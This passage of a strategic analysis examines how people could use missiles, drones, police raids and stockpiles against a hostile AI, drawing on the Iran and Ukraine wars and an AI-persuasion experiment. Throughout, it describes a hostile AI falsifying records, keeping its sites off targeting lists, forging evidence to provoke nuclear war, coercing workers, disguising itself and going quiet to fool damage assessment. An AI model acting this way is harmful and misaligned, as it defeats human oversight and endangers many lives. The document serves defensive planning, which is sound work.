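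But spare capacity is limited. Suppose an AI has ten equal sites, each 80% busy. If it loses two, the other eight can take over all the work by running at full capacity. If it loses five, the remaining five can do only 62.5% of it. Amazon's customers could move to data centers elsewhere in a mostly peaceful world, and Russian refineries had idle equipment. A campaign against a hostile AI would have to be broad enough to exhaust its spare capacity before it did much good, so a first strike on one or two sites might look like a complete failure even if the strategy was sound.

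An AI might be much worse at repair than a human owner. According to the bombing survey, Germany had as many as 350,000 people repairing bombed plants and building new ones, including underground, and it still could not keep up with the bombing of its oil plants. Amazon can hire contractors and order parts from companies that want its business. An AI at war with humanity would need its own robots and its own supply of transformers, chillers and cable. No existing robots could rebuild a burnt-out data center by themselves. If an AI had robots that could, they could work all night under fire and never refuse, and repairs might be much faster than any in the historical record.

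The AI might use people for repairs instead. Germany's repair crews included many forced laborers, and an AI could similarly threaten or deceive workers. Each repeat raid would then kill some of the people the bombers were fighting for, and commanders might stop well before the 22nd attack on a site.

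## Whether people would still control the weapons and know where to aim

Unlike the crews that bombed Leuna, people fighting a hostile AI might not be able to trust their maps, aircraft or orders. The AI wouldn't need to win an air battle if it could break one link in the kill chain. How easily it could do that depends a lot on which link it attacks, and on whether people are trying to hit a gigawatt campus or a few rented racks.

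### Finding the right building

A gigawatt data center campus is very hard to hide from satellites or from the utility that powers it. An AI that had broken into the utility could falsify the meter readings, but it would struggle to alter every satellite company's archive, and the people who worked on the site would remember where it is. People could also print a list of the largest campuses now and keep it in a safe.

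The list wouldn't show which campuses run the hostile AI. From outside, a data center answering customers' questions looks much like one running an AI that is planning a war. The owner's records should show what each machine is doing, but the AI might have falsified them. OpenAI was slow to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face even though nobody had tampered with its records.

Suppose a country has 5,000 data centers and hostile copies run in 200 of them. Analysts have a test, perhaps based on network traffic, that catches 90% of the hostile sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 180 hostile sites and 240 harmless ones, so if an air force bombed the whole list, most of the buildings it destroyed would be harmless. Checking the flagged sites with a second, independent test with the same error rates would cut the list to 162 hostile sites and 12 harmless ones.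 But the second test would take time, and the AI might have corrupted the data behind both.

Many of the 162 buildings would also be doing useful work. If the AI rented a few racks in each, most of the computers there would still be handling payments, medical records and deliveries. The AI could also plant false evidence that pointed to a building people badly needed, or to a rival country. The players in RAND's exercise struggled to work out who had attacked them even though no one had planted false evidence.

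The target is much easier to identify when the AI openly holds a site. If it has locked out the technicians and its robots are shooting at the police, people can tell that it controls the site without a statistical test. So uncertainty about where to aim is a serious obstacle to bombing a scattered AI, but much less of one to bombing an entrenched AI.

### Choosing targets with AI

Armed forces were already using AI to help choose targets in 2026. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in its attack on Iran, although President Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. OpenAI quickly signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and xAI agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. Israel had reportedly used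 AI to identify Hamas targets in an earlier war.

Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Angelo that in the Second World War and Vietnam, going from gathering intelligence to flying a bombing mission could take up to six months. He said AI had greatly shortened that time, and that the speed and number of the strikes on Iran would have been almost impossible without it. He also thought AI could multiply errors. Jones is an outside observer, and the report about Claude doesn't show what the model did, so it is unclear how heavily officers relied on it.

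If armed forces relied heavily on an AI model to recommend targets, a hostile AI could protect itself by keeping its own sites off the list. It might be a copy of that model, or it might break into the system that runs it. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 targets a day, and ten officers each spend twelve hours a day checking them. Each target gets about seven minutes of one officer's time. That may be enough to notice that a target is a hospital, but the officers can't check a warehouse that never appears on the list, and the AI could keep the rest of the list accurate.

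The officers could stop using AI and go back to doing the work by hand. This would make very little difference for the largest sites, because a data center doesn't move, and even a six-month process is fast enough if people finish it before the war. The loss of the AI's help would matter much more when they hunted for small sites that the enemy kept changing.

### Whether the weapons would obey

Steckler points out that most American military equipment is kept off the internet, which is a good argument against the idea that an AI could take over an army from a laptop. But a weapon without an internet connection still receives software updates, mission data and spare parts. Around 2010, the malicious software Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, even though the plant's control computers were not connected to the internet.

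In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the results of cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 on weapons still under development. Testers routinely found weaknesses that could ruin a mission. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of basic faults such as poor password management. The officials in charge of the weapons believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total.

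Those findings are old, and GAO warned at the time that developers might fix the weaknesses before soldiers got the weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers whether weapons programs do their cyber tests on time, not what the tests find. Fewer major programs completed key assessments before the relevant milestone than in the previous year. Only 4 of 19 programs meant to deliver weapons quickly had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so in time. The program to fit a new radar to the B-52 bomber plans to run two key cyber tests after production starts, when problems are harder to fix.

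The F-35 fighter shows how much modern aircraft depend on software. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports in *F-35 Lightning II* that testers carried out only three of the nine cyber tests planned for fiscal year 2025, mainly because their team had lost staff. They also had to work on permanently grounded aircraft, which limited what they could try. The program had fixed many cyber weaknesses, but the tests found more. Ground crews use a networked computer system to manage maintenance, and pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. No enemy caused those resets, but they suggest how much trouble an enemy could cause.

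GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts had limited the depth and breadth of oversight by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO was warning of a risk and had not confirmed a case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Pentagon needs to invest heavily in its test facilities if they are to imitate enemies that use AI. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone has thoroughly tested these weapons against an attacker as capable as a hostile AI might be.

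A hostile AI would have fewer ways to interfere with simpler weapons. A cruise missile needs a route planned on a computer and usually relies on satellite navigation, although it can steer less accurately using its own motion sensors. A trained gun crew can aim an unguided shell with a map, an optical sight and printed tables. But most guns reach only a few dozen kilometers, so they would have to get closer to the AI than missile launchers would.

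Armed forces could reduce the danger by keeping weapons, crews and procedures that work offline. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that connecting a weapon to a network gives the enemy a way to defeat it remotely, so soldiers must be able to fight without networks. But it describes the Pentagon as unlikely to pay for separate fleets of digital and analog weapons.

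Having several types of missile also makes it harder for the AI to disable them all. Suppose it has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that disables every missile of a given type. A military with one type has a 30% chance of losing its whole arsenal. With three types that share no software or navigation, the chance falls to 2.7%. Real weapons often share these, especially satellite navigation, so the true figure would be between 2.7% and 30%.

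American forces have had mixed results in simulated cyberattacks. DOT&E concluded from its 2022 assessments that experienced cyber defenders could help commands keep operating during an attack, even with only some of the recommended protections in place. The following year, it found that relatively simple attacks had disrupted critical missions.

This is a strong reply to the fear that an AI could disable every weapon at once. The AI would have to get into many unrelated systems, and crews would start disconnecting equipment as soon as the first systems failed. The reply is much weaker for the newest long-range weapons, which an AI might plausibly keep out of action for the first days or weeks. Armies would also need to teach gunners to aim by hand before a war, because gunners who had never done it couldn't learn quickly enough once the fighting began.

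### Deciding to strike at home or abroad

Even with a reliable missile and a confirmed target, somebody has to order the attack. The site may be on the government's own soil and belong to one of the country's largest companies. The government could first order the company to shut it down, have the utility cut its power, or send in the police. A president who wanted to bomb it would have to explain why these measures had failed, possibly while the company's engineers, misled by false logs, were saying on television that nothing was wrong.

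A site at home does have military advantages. The government can get the building plans and faces no foreign air defenses. If soldiers can fight their way in, they can destroy the right room with explosives and leave the rest of the building standing.

If the site is in a nuclear-armed country, the main danger is that its government will take the attack for the start of a war. The country's radar operators can't be sure that an incoming missile is aimed at a data center rather than a command bunker. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about running that risk partly because they disagree about how much harm the AI would do.

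Let P be the probability that a site runs the hostile AI, B the harm a strike would prevent if it does, and C the expected harm from the strike itself. The strike is worth ordering if P × B is greater than C. In the invented numbers used here, destroying the data center counts as 1 unit of harm and a nuclear war as 1,000 units.

| Where the site is | Chance of nuclear war | C | P needed if B = 20 | P needed if B = 100 |
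|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear-armed state that agrees to the strike | 0.1% | 2 | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear-armed state that objects | 2% | 21 | Never worth it | 21% |

In the last row, with B at 20, even certainty about the target doesn't justify the strike. Getting the other government's consent helps more than any improvement in intelligence. But someone who expects the AI to kill everyone might put B at 10,000, and would attack over the other government's objections on a 0.21% chance that the target is the right one. An AI could easily manipulate people who reason like that, and could provoke a nuclear war by forging a little evidence.

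### What an experiment on persuasion found

An AI might find it easier to stop people from ordering a missile launch than to stop the missile itself. The best evidence on how well current AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with almost 19,000 conversations involving 6,923 people.

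In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group |
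|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The human experts had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Still, among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on which group of humans they talked to.

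The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

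In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

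### What it means for commanders and voters

Unlike someone deciding what to do with a pound, a general deciding whether to bomb a data center has a staff to check claims, receives orders through channels that verify the sender, and would be wary of a stranger who wanted to argue about her orders. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI could talk a commander out of a strike. It does suggest keeping messages short and slow as a simple precaution, because that removed the AI's advantage.

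But the experiment may also understate the danger. Its participants didn't know the AI, which had only fifteen minutes to persuade them, whereas an officer may have used an AI assistant every day for years and come to trust it. A hostile AI could also mislead her without any argument by forging the intelligence report she is reading.

Voters are more like the people in the experiment. Whether to bomb a domestic company's data centers is a policy question, and many people already discuss politics with chatbots. The fading of the effect might not matter much, since an AI that needed a month to finish moving its copies would only have to keep the public divided that long. But a 13-point shift in average agreement does not mean votes would shift by 13 points, and the participants had agreed to take part in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI may be very persuasive and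 still have trouble reaching the people it wants to persuade.

How many people an AI needs to persuade depends on whether it wants to cause an action or prevent one. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest security rules that require several people to act together. Suppose five officials must all approve a strike, and the AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each one. Its chance of getting all five to approve a strike it wants is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Its chance of getting at least one to block a strike it fears is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

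If any one of the five could order a strike alone, those two probabilities would swap. A government therefore has to decide which mistake it fears more, and most sensibly guard their most dangerous weapons against unauthorized use. An AI whose only goal is to be left alone benefits from that caution. One compromise would be to decide, before the AI can argue, what evidence would justify cutting the power to a site or bombing it.

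### Whether open war would unite people

An AI's influence might collapse once it started killing people. Americans had argued for years about whether to stay out of the Second World War, but after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, only one member of Congress voted against declaring war. People facing an openly hostile AI might unite just as quickly, and an official who had hesitated to bomb a data center might go ahead.

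That seems right when it is obvious who attacked, as it was at Pearl Harbor in 1941. But if a power grid were shut down, people might argue for weeks over whether an AI, a criminal gang or a foreign government had done it. The AI might also have human allies, possibly including a country that depended on it. Unity would help a lot if the AI fought openly, but it would help little before then, when bombing would probably do the most good.

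Open appeals from a known enemy would probably do badly, though the available evidence gives this only weak support. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. But an "AI" label is much milder than knowing that the writer has just killed thousands of people, and it would be surprising if that knowledge made no difference.

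A sensible AI would hide its identity, though. It could pose as a worried engineer or a constituent, or give its arguments to a real politician who believed them. Participants in the experiment rated the slowed-down AI as more humanlike than the fast one, so a disguised AI might have to slow down and lose some of its persuasive power to avoid suspicion. Distrust would limit what it could do openly, but people would still need a way to check who was writing to them, such as meeting in person.

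### Knowing when to stop

The last step in the kill chain is checking the damage, and the AI could make this harder by switching off its surviving servers for a month. Satellites would detect no heat from them, and network engineers would see no traffic. Suppose commanders think there is a 50% chance that copies have survived, and an 80% chance that any surviving copies would stay quiet for the month. After a month of silence, the chance that copies survive would only fall to about 44% (0.4 out of 0.9). Meanwhile, the pressure to end the bombing and turn the power back on would have grown every day.

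## What tanks, shells, aircraft and interceptors could each do

Most of an army's weapons would be no help against an AI in a rented data center, although the strike calculations treated all weapons as much the same. How useful the weapons would be depends a lot on whether people can simply walk up to the building.

### When people can reach the building

If people control the ground around a data center, blowing up the building is usually a bad way to stop the AI inside. Police can go in with the owner's keys, and a technician can disconnect the right racks without touching a bank's computers next to them. If the building is unsafe to enter, an engineer can cut its power at the substation. Backup generators would keep the computers running until the fuel ran out, often after a day or two, so the police would also have to turn back fuel trucks. A few shells could wreck the substation's transformers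 in minutes, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, and the same substation might supply a hospital.

A captured server is also more useful than a destroyed one. Investigators may learn from its logs where else the AI has been sending files, and researchers can study the copy of the AI on it, as the players in RAND's exercise wanted. A technician in the room can see that the machines are off, so nobody has to guess at the damage from satellite images.

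Against a scattered AI, the advantage of raids over missiles is even larger. Suppose the AI rents racks at 2,000 sites in countries willing to help. Bombing every site with four missiles each would take 8,000 missiles. Before the war with Iran, the United States had about 3,100 Tomahawks, cruise missiles fired from ships and submarines, and 4,400 JASSMs, which aircraft carry, according to estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*. Those 7,500 missiles would not have been enough. A hundred teams of police and technicians, each clearing two sites a day, would finish in ten days.

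The AI would try to move its copies before a team arrived, and might wipe its logs when it saw the team, so the raids would work best if they all happened at once. But the AI would have the same chance to move its copies between waves of missiles.

### How much defense it would take to keep people out

The only obstacle to the technicians might be a locked door, or security guards who think they are protecting an ordinary employer. Police regularly deal with both, and soldiers could overcome a few dozen armed guards without shelling the building. Drones would be a much greater obstacle. In Ukraine, they have made the strip within about 20 kilometers of the front so dangerous that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, according to a Ukrainian military spokesman in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). An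 AI with a few thousand cheap drones might keep an army away from its data center.

Stopping missiles costs far more. *Last Rounds?*, an analysis of American munitions by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the price of an AMRAAM, one of the cheaper missiles that can shoot down a cruise missile, at about $1 million. The defender also needs radars, launchers and many spare missiles. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, from the US Congressional Budget Office, estimates that protecting 100 sites from small drones alone would cost $7.4 billion, or $74 million per site, plus $500 million a year to operate the equipment. That estimate doesn't include defense against cruise missiles.

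So a wide range of defenses would probably keep out soldiers but not missiles. Conventional munitions would be most valuable against an AI with such defenses, because people could no longer switch it off by hand but could still destroy the site from a distance.

Defenses that would stop a police raid but not a missile cover a wide range of spending, but an AI might not stay in that range for long. If it won over a government that already had an air force, that country's air defenses would protect its data centers from the first day. If it started with one site and a few robots, it would have to build or buy air defenses while people were watching, and it could be vulnerable to missiles for months after police could no longer raid it.

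| Weapon | Reachable AI | Scattered AI | Entrenched AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and bombers | Almost no use | Large known sites that people can't enter | Air defenses, power supply, data centers, factories |
| Attack drones | Almost no use | Outdoor cooling units and transformers at those sites | The same equipment, and robots near the front |
| Artillery | Almost no use | Almost no use | Robots and equipment within a few dozen kilometers |
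| Tanks | Almost no use | Almost no use | Support for an assault, if the AI has few drones |
| Infantry and police | Seizing the site | Searching many small sites | Entering sites once other weapons have broken the defenses |
| Air defense | Almost no use | Protection from hijacked drones | Protection for cities, bases and power stations |

### Missiles, bombs and long-range drones

In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, or about 330 a day. According to CSIS, they at first relied heavily on long-range missiles, which let ships and aircraft stay out of reach of Iran's air defenses. Once they had destroyed those defenses, they mostly used short-range bombs.

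A 1,000-pound bomb with a JDAM guidance kit costs less than $100,000, while a JASSM missile delivers the same payload accurately for $2.6 million. The illustrative 800 weapons for 200 sites would cost under $80 million as bombs and about $2.1 billion as JASSMs.

A campaign against an entrenched AI would probably begin the same way, with missiles fired at radars and launchers, followed by bombs dropped on substations, data centers and factories. If the AI had no air defenses, pilots could use bombs from the start. But if it could replace its radars and launchers as fast as people destroyed them, the attackers would never be able to stop using the expensive missiles. The Iran campaign is encouraging only for a war against an enemy with fairly weak defenses. CSIS doubts that American aircraft could operate as freely over China, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile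 stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), and an AI protected by a great power would be just as hard to reach.

Cheap long-range drones fall somewhere between missiles and bombs. The United States has copied Iran's Shahed-136, the model for many of the drones in the Gulf and Ukraine. The copy, called LUCAS, costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles. Its 40-pound warhead is too small to bring down a large building, but it could seriously damage the chillers and transformers outside. A military could buy 74 of them for the price of one JASSM. The AI could shoot them down more easily than a JASSM, so the real advantage would be smaller than 74 to 1, but they would at least force it to spend money defending equipment that it couldn't put under a roof.

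### Drones, tanks and shells in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available guide to a fight against an AI's robots, because small armed drones now cause most of the casualties there. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones, Kyiv Independent reported. In January, Latvian intelligence estimated that drones caused 70–80% of casualties on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* puts the drone share of Russian losses in March at 96%.

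The March and September figures are hard to reconcile. Ukraine counted almost 34,000 casualties from drones in March, only slightly more than in September, so a large drop in those casualties can't explain why drones' share fell to 70%. Other weapons may have killed and wounded far more Russians in September, but it seems more likely that the two figures measure different things. Ukraine's figures may also favor drones, because its units earn points toward new equipment for verified hits, and drone hits are easier to verify because drones, unlike shells, film their targets.

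Even if the true share were only 60%, tanks would be vulnerable. A tank costs millions of dollars, and a drone that costs a few hundred can spot or disable it. Drones now do many of the tank's old jobs on both sides. A tank could still break through a roadblock or shield infantry from gunfire, so it might help against an AI that had guards and very few drones. Such an AI would be unusual, since drones are among the first weapons anyone with a small factory would build.

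Artillery has kept more of its value. Guns can fire in fog and high wind, when small drones often can't fly, and nobody can jam an ordinary shell. An army fighting an entrenched AI along a front line would want artillery for the same reasons. In early 2024, a NATO official estimated that Russia was firing about 10,000 shells a day and Ukraine about 2,000. Drones have since taken over much of artillery's work, but the figures show roughly how many shells a long ground war can consume.

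Early in the war in Ukraine, jammers could often cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides then began flying drones controlled through a long optical fiber, which jammers can't affect, and drones with software that steers the last part of the flight after the link fails. Ukraine has also built interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each and ram or blow up larger attack drones. A unit at the front now needs jammers, nets, guns and interceptors, because each stops only some drones.

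An AI's drones might be even harder to jam, since a drone with a good enough chip on board doesn't need a pilot. But a small chip can run only a small model, and heavy jamming could cut the drones off from the larger AI that planned the attack. They would keep fighting but might adapt slowly when something unexpected happened.

The Latvian assessment also found that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. If that held in a war against an AI, people would have great trouble taking ground that the AI held, but the AI would also have trouble expanding beyond the region where it started. This would favor people if the region was small and couldn't supply its own chips, but it would favor the AI if the region contained a complete industrial economy.

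### Robots would not be afraid

Much of artillery's effect in a human war comes from frightening people. Soldiers under shellfire take cover, where they can't advance or shoot accurately, so shelling can hold up an attack even if it hits hardly anyone. Robots would have no reason to stop unless the AI judged that preserving them mattered more than continuing the attack. Gunners would therefore have to hit the robots or destroy the road in front of them, which could take many more shells.

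Drones also wear soldiers down. People who can't leave a shelter for weeks lose sleep, run short of food and sometimes surrender. Armies usually collapse long before all their soldiers are dead, and governments often make peace because voters can't stand the losses. None of this would happen to a force of robots, although all of it could still happen to the people fighting them. The casualty figures from Ukraine count people, who can bleed to death, so they are of little use for estimating how many drones it would take to disable a robot.

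The limits on a robot army would be mechanical. If an AI has 6,000 fighting robots and builds 1,000 a month while people destroy 1,500, its army shrinks by 500 a month and lasts a year. If bombers halve the factories' output, the army shrinks by 1,000 a month and lasts six months. A commander fighting soldiers might hope to win sooner by breaking their will, but the main ways to shorten a war against robots are to destroy more of them at the front or to cut off their replacements, spare parts and electricity. Long-range strikes would therefore be more important than they have been in Ukraine, and a long artillery duel would be less attractive.

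### Air defense

Interceptors are missiles that shoot down other missiles and aircraft. They can't damage a data center, but they would help keep people's cities, airfields and power stations working while other weapons attacked the AI. They would be close to essential if an entrenched AI had missile factories or had hijacked a country's missiles.

Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war. A week in, its drone launches had fallen by 83% and its missile launches by 90%, which is a large part of why American interceptors lasted. An AI with working factories might not slow down so soon.

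CSIS sees no good substitute for three American systems that intercept ballistic missiles: Patriot, THAAD, which works at higher altitudes, and the navy's Standard Missiles. Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) reports CBO estimates that replacing a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a THAAD interceptor about $12 million. An AI could build more than 100 drones like LUCAS for the price of one Patriot interceptor, so defenders would have to save Patriots for ballistic missiles and use guided rockets, guns and small interceptor drones against the LUCAS-type drones.

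### What is in stock

Stockpile sizes are classified, so all the figures are estimates from budget documents, leaks and press reports. In its November 10 update, CSIS estimated that American forces had used about a third each of their prewar Tomahawks and JASSMs. That would leave roughly 2,100 Tomahawks and 2,900 JASSMs, or 5,000 missiles in all.

Interceptor stocks are much more depleted. CSIS estimated that the number of Patriots fell from 2,330 at the start of the war to fewer than 850 by the end of July, and the number of THAAD interceptors from 452 to about 250, according to The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026). In December, Elbalad News' *نيويورك تايمز*, relaying the New York Times, reported that American forces had fired more than 1,500 Patriots and had fewer than 1,700 left. The two accounts roughly agree on the number fired but not on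 the number left. CSIS doesn't count perhaps 400 older Patriots, but that would explain only part of the gap.

Output is low for nearly everything, compared with the plans.

| Munition | Current output | Planned output |
|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shells | 36,000 a month | 100,000 a month |
| Tomahawk | Fewer than 200 a year | More than 1,000 a year |
| Patriot (PAC-3 MSE) | About 600 a year | 2,000 a year by 2030 |
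| THAAD interceptors | 96 a year (capacity) | 400 a year |

The Tomahawk figure comes from PBS. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* gives only about 60 a year, but also cites analysts who say the Pentagon receives about 15 a month. About half of the new Patriots go to other countries. The THAAD line can make 96 interceptors a year but has delivered none since August 2023, and deliveries should resume by April 2027.

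The US Army planned to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general found that it was making 36,000 a month in March 2026, up from 14,000 before the expansion, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). Lenta.ru's *В США испугались дефицита снарядов* (2026) reported that an Army official had told Congress in February the figure was about 56,000. The lower figure is probably right, since the Army confirmed it again in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. At 36,000 a month, the Army makes about 1,200 shells a day, fewer than Ukraine was firing in early 2024, when it was badly short of them.

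### Why a rise in output takes years

A government that decided to build more missiles after a hostile AI appeared would probably get them too late. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between a budget request and the delivery of the last missile in the order. Congress has to approve the money, the first missile arrives around three years later, and the rest take another year. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* gives a wait of two to four years even after the Pentagon has signed the order.

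Money can do little to shorten this, because the factories don't exist. After the Cold War, the Pentagon told defense companies to merge or find other business, and the number of main contractors in aerospace and defense fell from 51 to 5. The survivors built plants for steady peacetime orders, with little spare capacity. A missile also needs parts from many suppliers, and CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, notes that a failure at any one step can hold up the rest. Solid rocket motors are now the tightest constraint, according to Gulf News. A hostile AI that wanted to keep missile stocks low might need to sabotage only one motor plant.

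Simple products have production problems too. The Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make metal bodies for 155 mm shells. The contractor tried to save time by adapting machinery for an older shell, and by March 2026 it had made no parts that met the specifications. Peck (2026) reported in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* that another company had delivered only 1.5% of the new 120 mm tank rounds that the government was due to receive between 2021 and 2026.

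Stocks of some fairly new weapons could recover sooner because more are already on order. American forces fired most of their Precision Strike Missiles, which are launched from trucks and can hit targets more than 500 kilometers away, but Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) reported that output was about 680 a year and that stocks could recover by late 2026. The same article estimated that Tomahawk stocks would recover in late 2030 or early 2031.

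### Where 800 weapons would come from

On these figures, the United States could fire 800 long-range missiles tomorrow, using about 16% of its remaining Tomahawks and JASSMs. If hardened sites raised the number to 2,000, it would use 40%. That is a lot to use while it also has to deter China and Russia, but it would still be possible.

Getting the Tomahawks within range could be harder. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 of them and has to return to port to reload. At 30 per ship, it would take 27 ships to carry 800. The 1,000 or so Tomahawks that the navy fired at Iran may have been nearly all it had in the region.

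A long campaign would run short of missiles much sooner. If the AI repaired its sites and people attacked all 200 again every month, using 800 missiles each time, the remaining 5,000 would last just over six months. Factories making 15 Tomahawks a month would need more than four years to replace even 800. At the planned rate of 1,000 a year, they would need under ten months. That would make a big difference to a second or third round of strikes, provided the factories reached that rate before the war began.

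But many of the 200 sites wouldn't need a long-range missile. Suppose 150 of them are in countries where people still control the ground, and engineers can cut the power. The other 50 would take 200 weapons per round. If the AI's air defenses cover only 20 of those sites, pilots can use guided bombs on the other 30, and each round needs 80 long-range missiles. The existing stock could then last about five years. This example is optimistic, but it shows why access matters more to the total than the exact size of the stockpile.

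### Which production lines each side would expand

Someone who expects a hostile AI to fight through networks and persuasion would leave nearly all of these production lines as they are. A thousand more Tomahawks would be no use against copies of the AI on hospital servers. The money would do more good spent on spare transformers, waterworks that can run without computers, and technicians who could shut down a site by hand. The likely exception is cheap defense against small drones, because an AI that broke into a drone fleet could use it to attack power stations. At CBO's prices, the $22.9 billion the Pentagon has agreed to pay for Tomahawks would protect about 300 sites.

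Someone who expects a hostile AI to have its own factories would want more long-range missiles, ordered years in advance. They would also want many guidance kits and cheap drones, since most of an AI's infrastructure would be soft equipment that a small warhead could damage. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, which Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) called a good start on rebuilding stocks after the war with Iran. Those missiles would also suit this purpose very well. Patriot and THAAD interceptors would come next, because an AI that could build missiles would fire them. The United States is already expanding most of these production lines to prepare for a possible war with China, so people who hold this view wouldn't need to persuade Congress that a hostile AI is likely.

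Neither side has much reason to ask for more tank ammunition. The case for more 155 mm shells depends on a long ground war against robots, which would start only if people had failed to stop the AI at several earlier points. The Army has good reasons to want 100,000 shells a month, mainly Russia, but the threat of a hostile AI adds very little to them.
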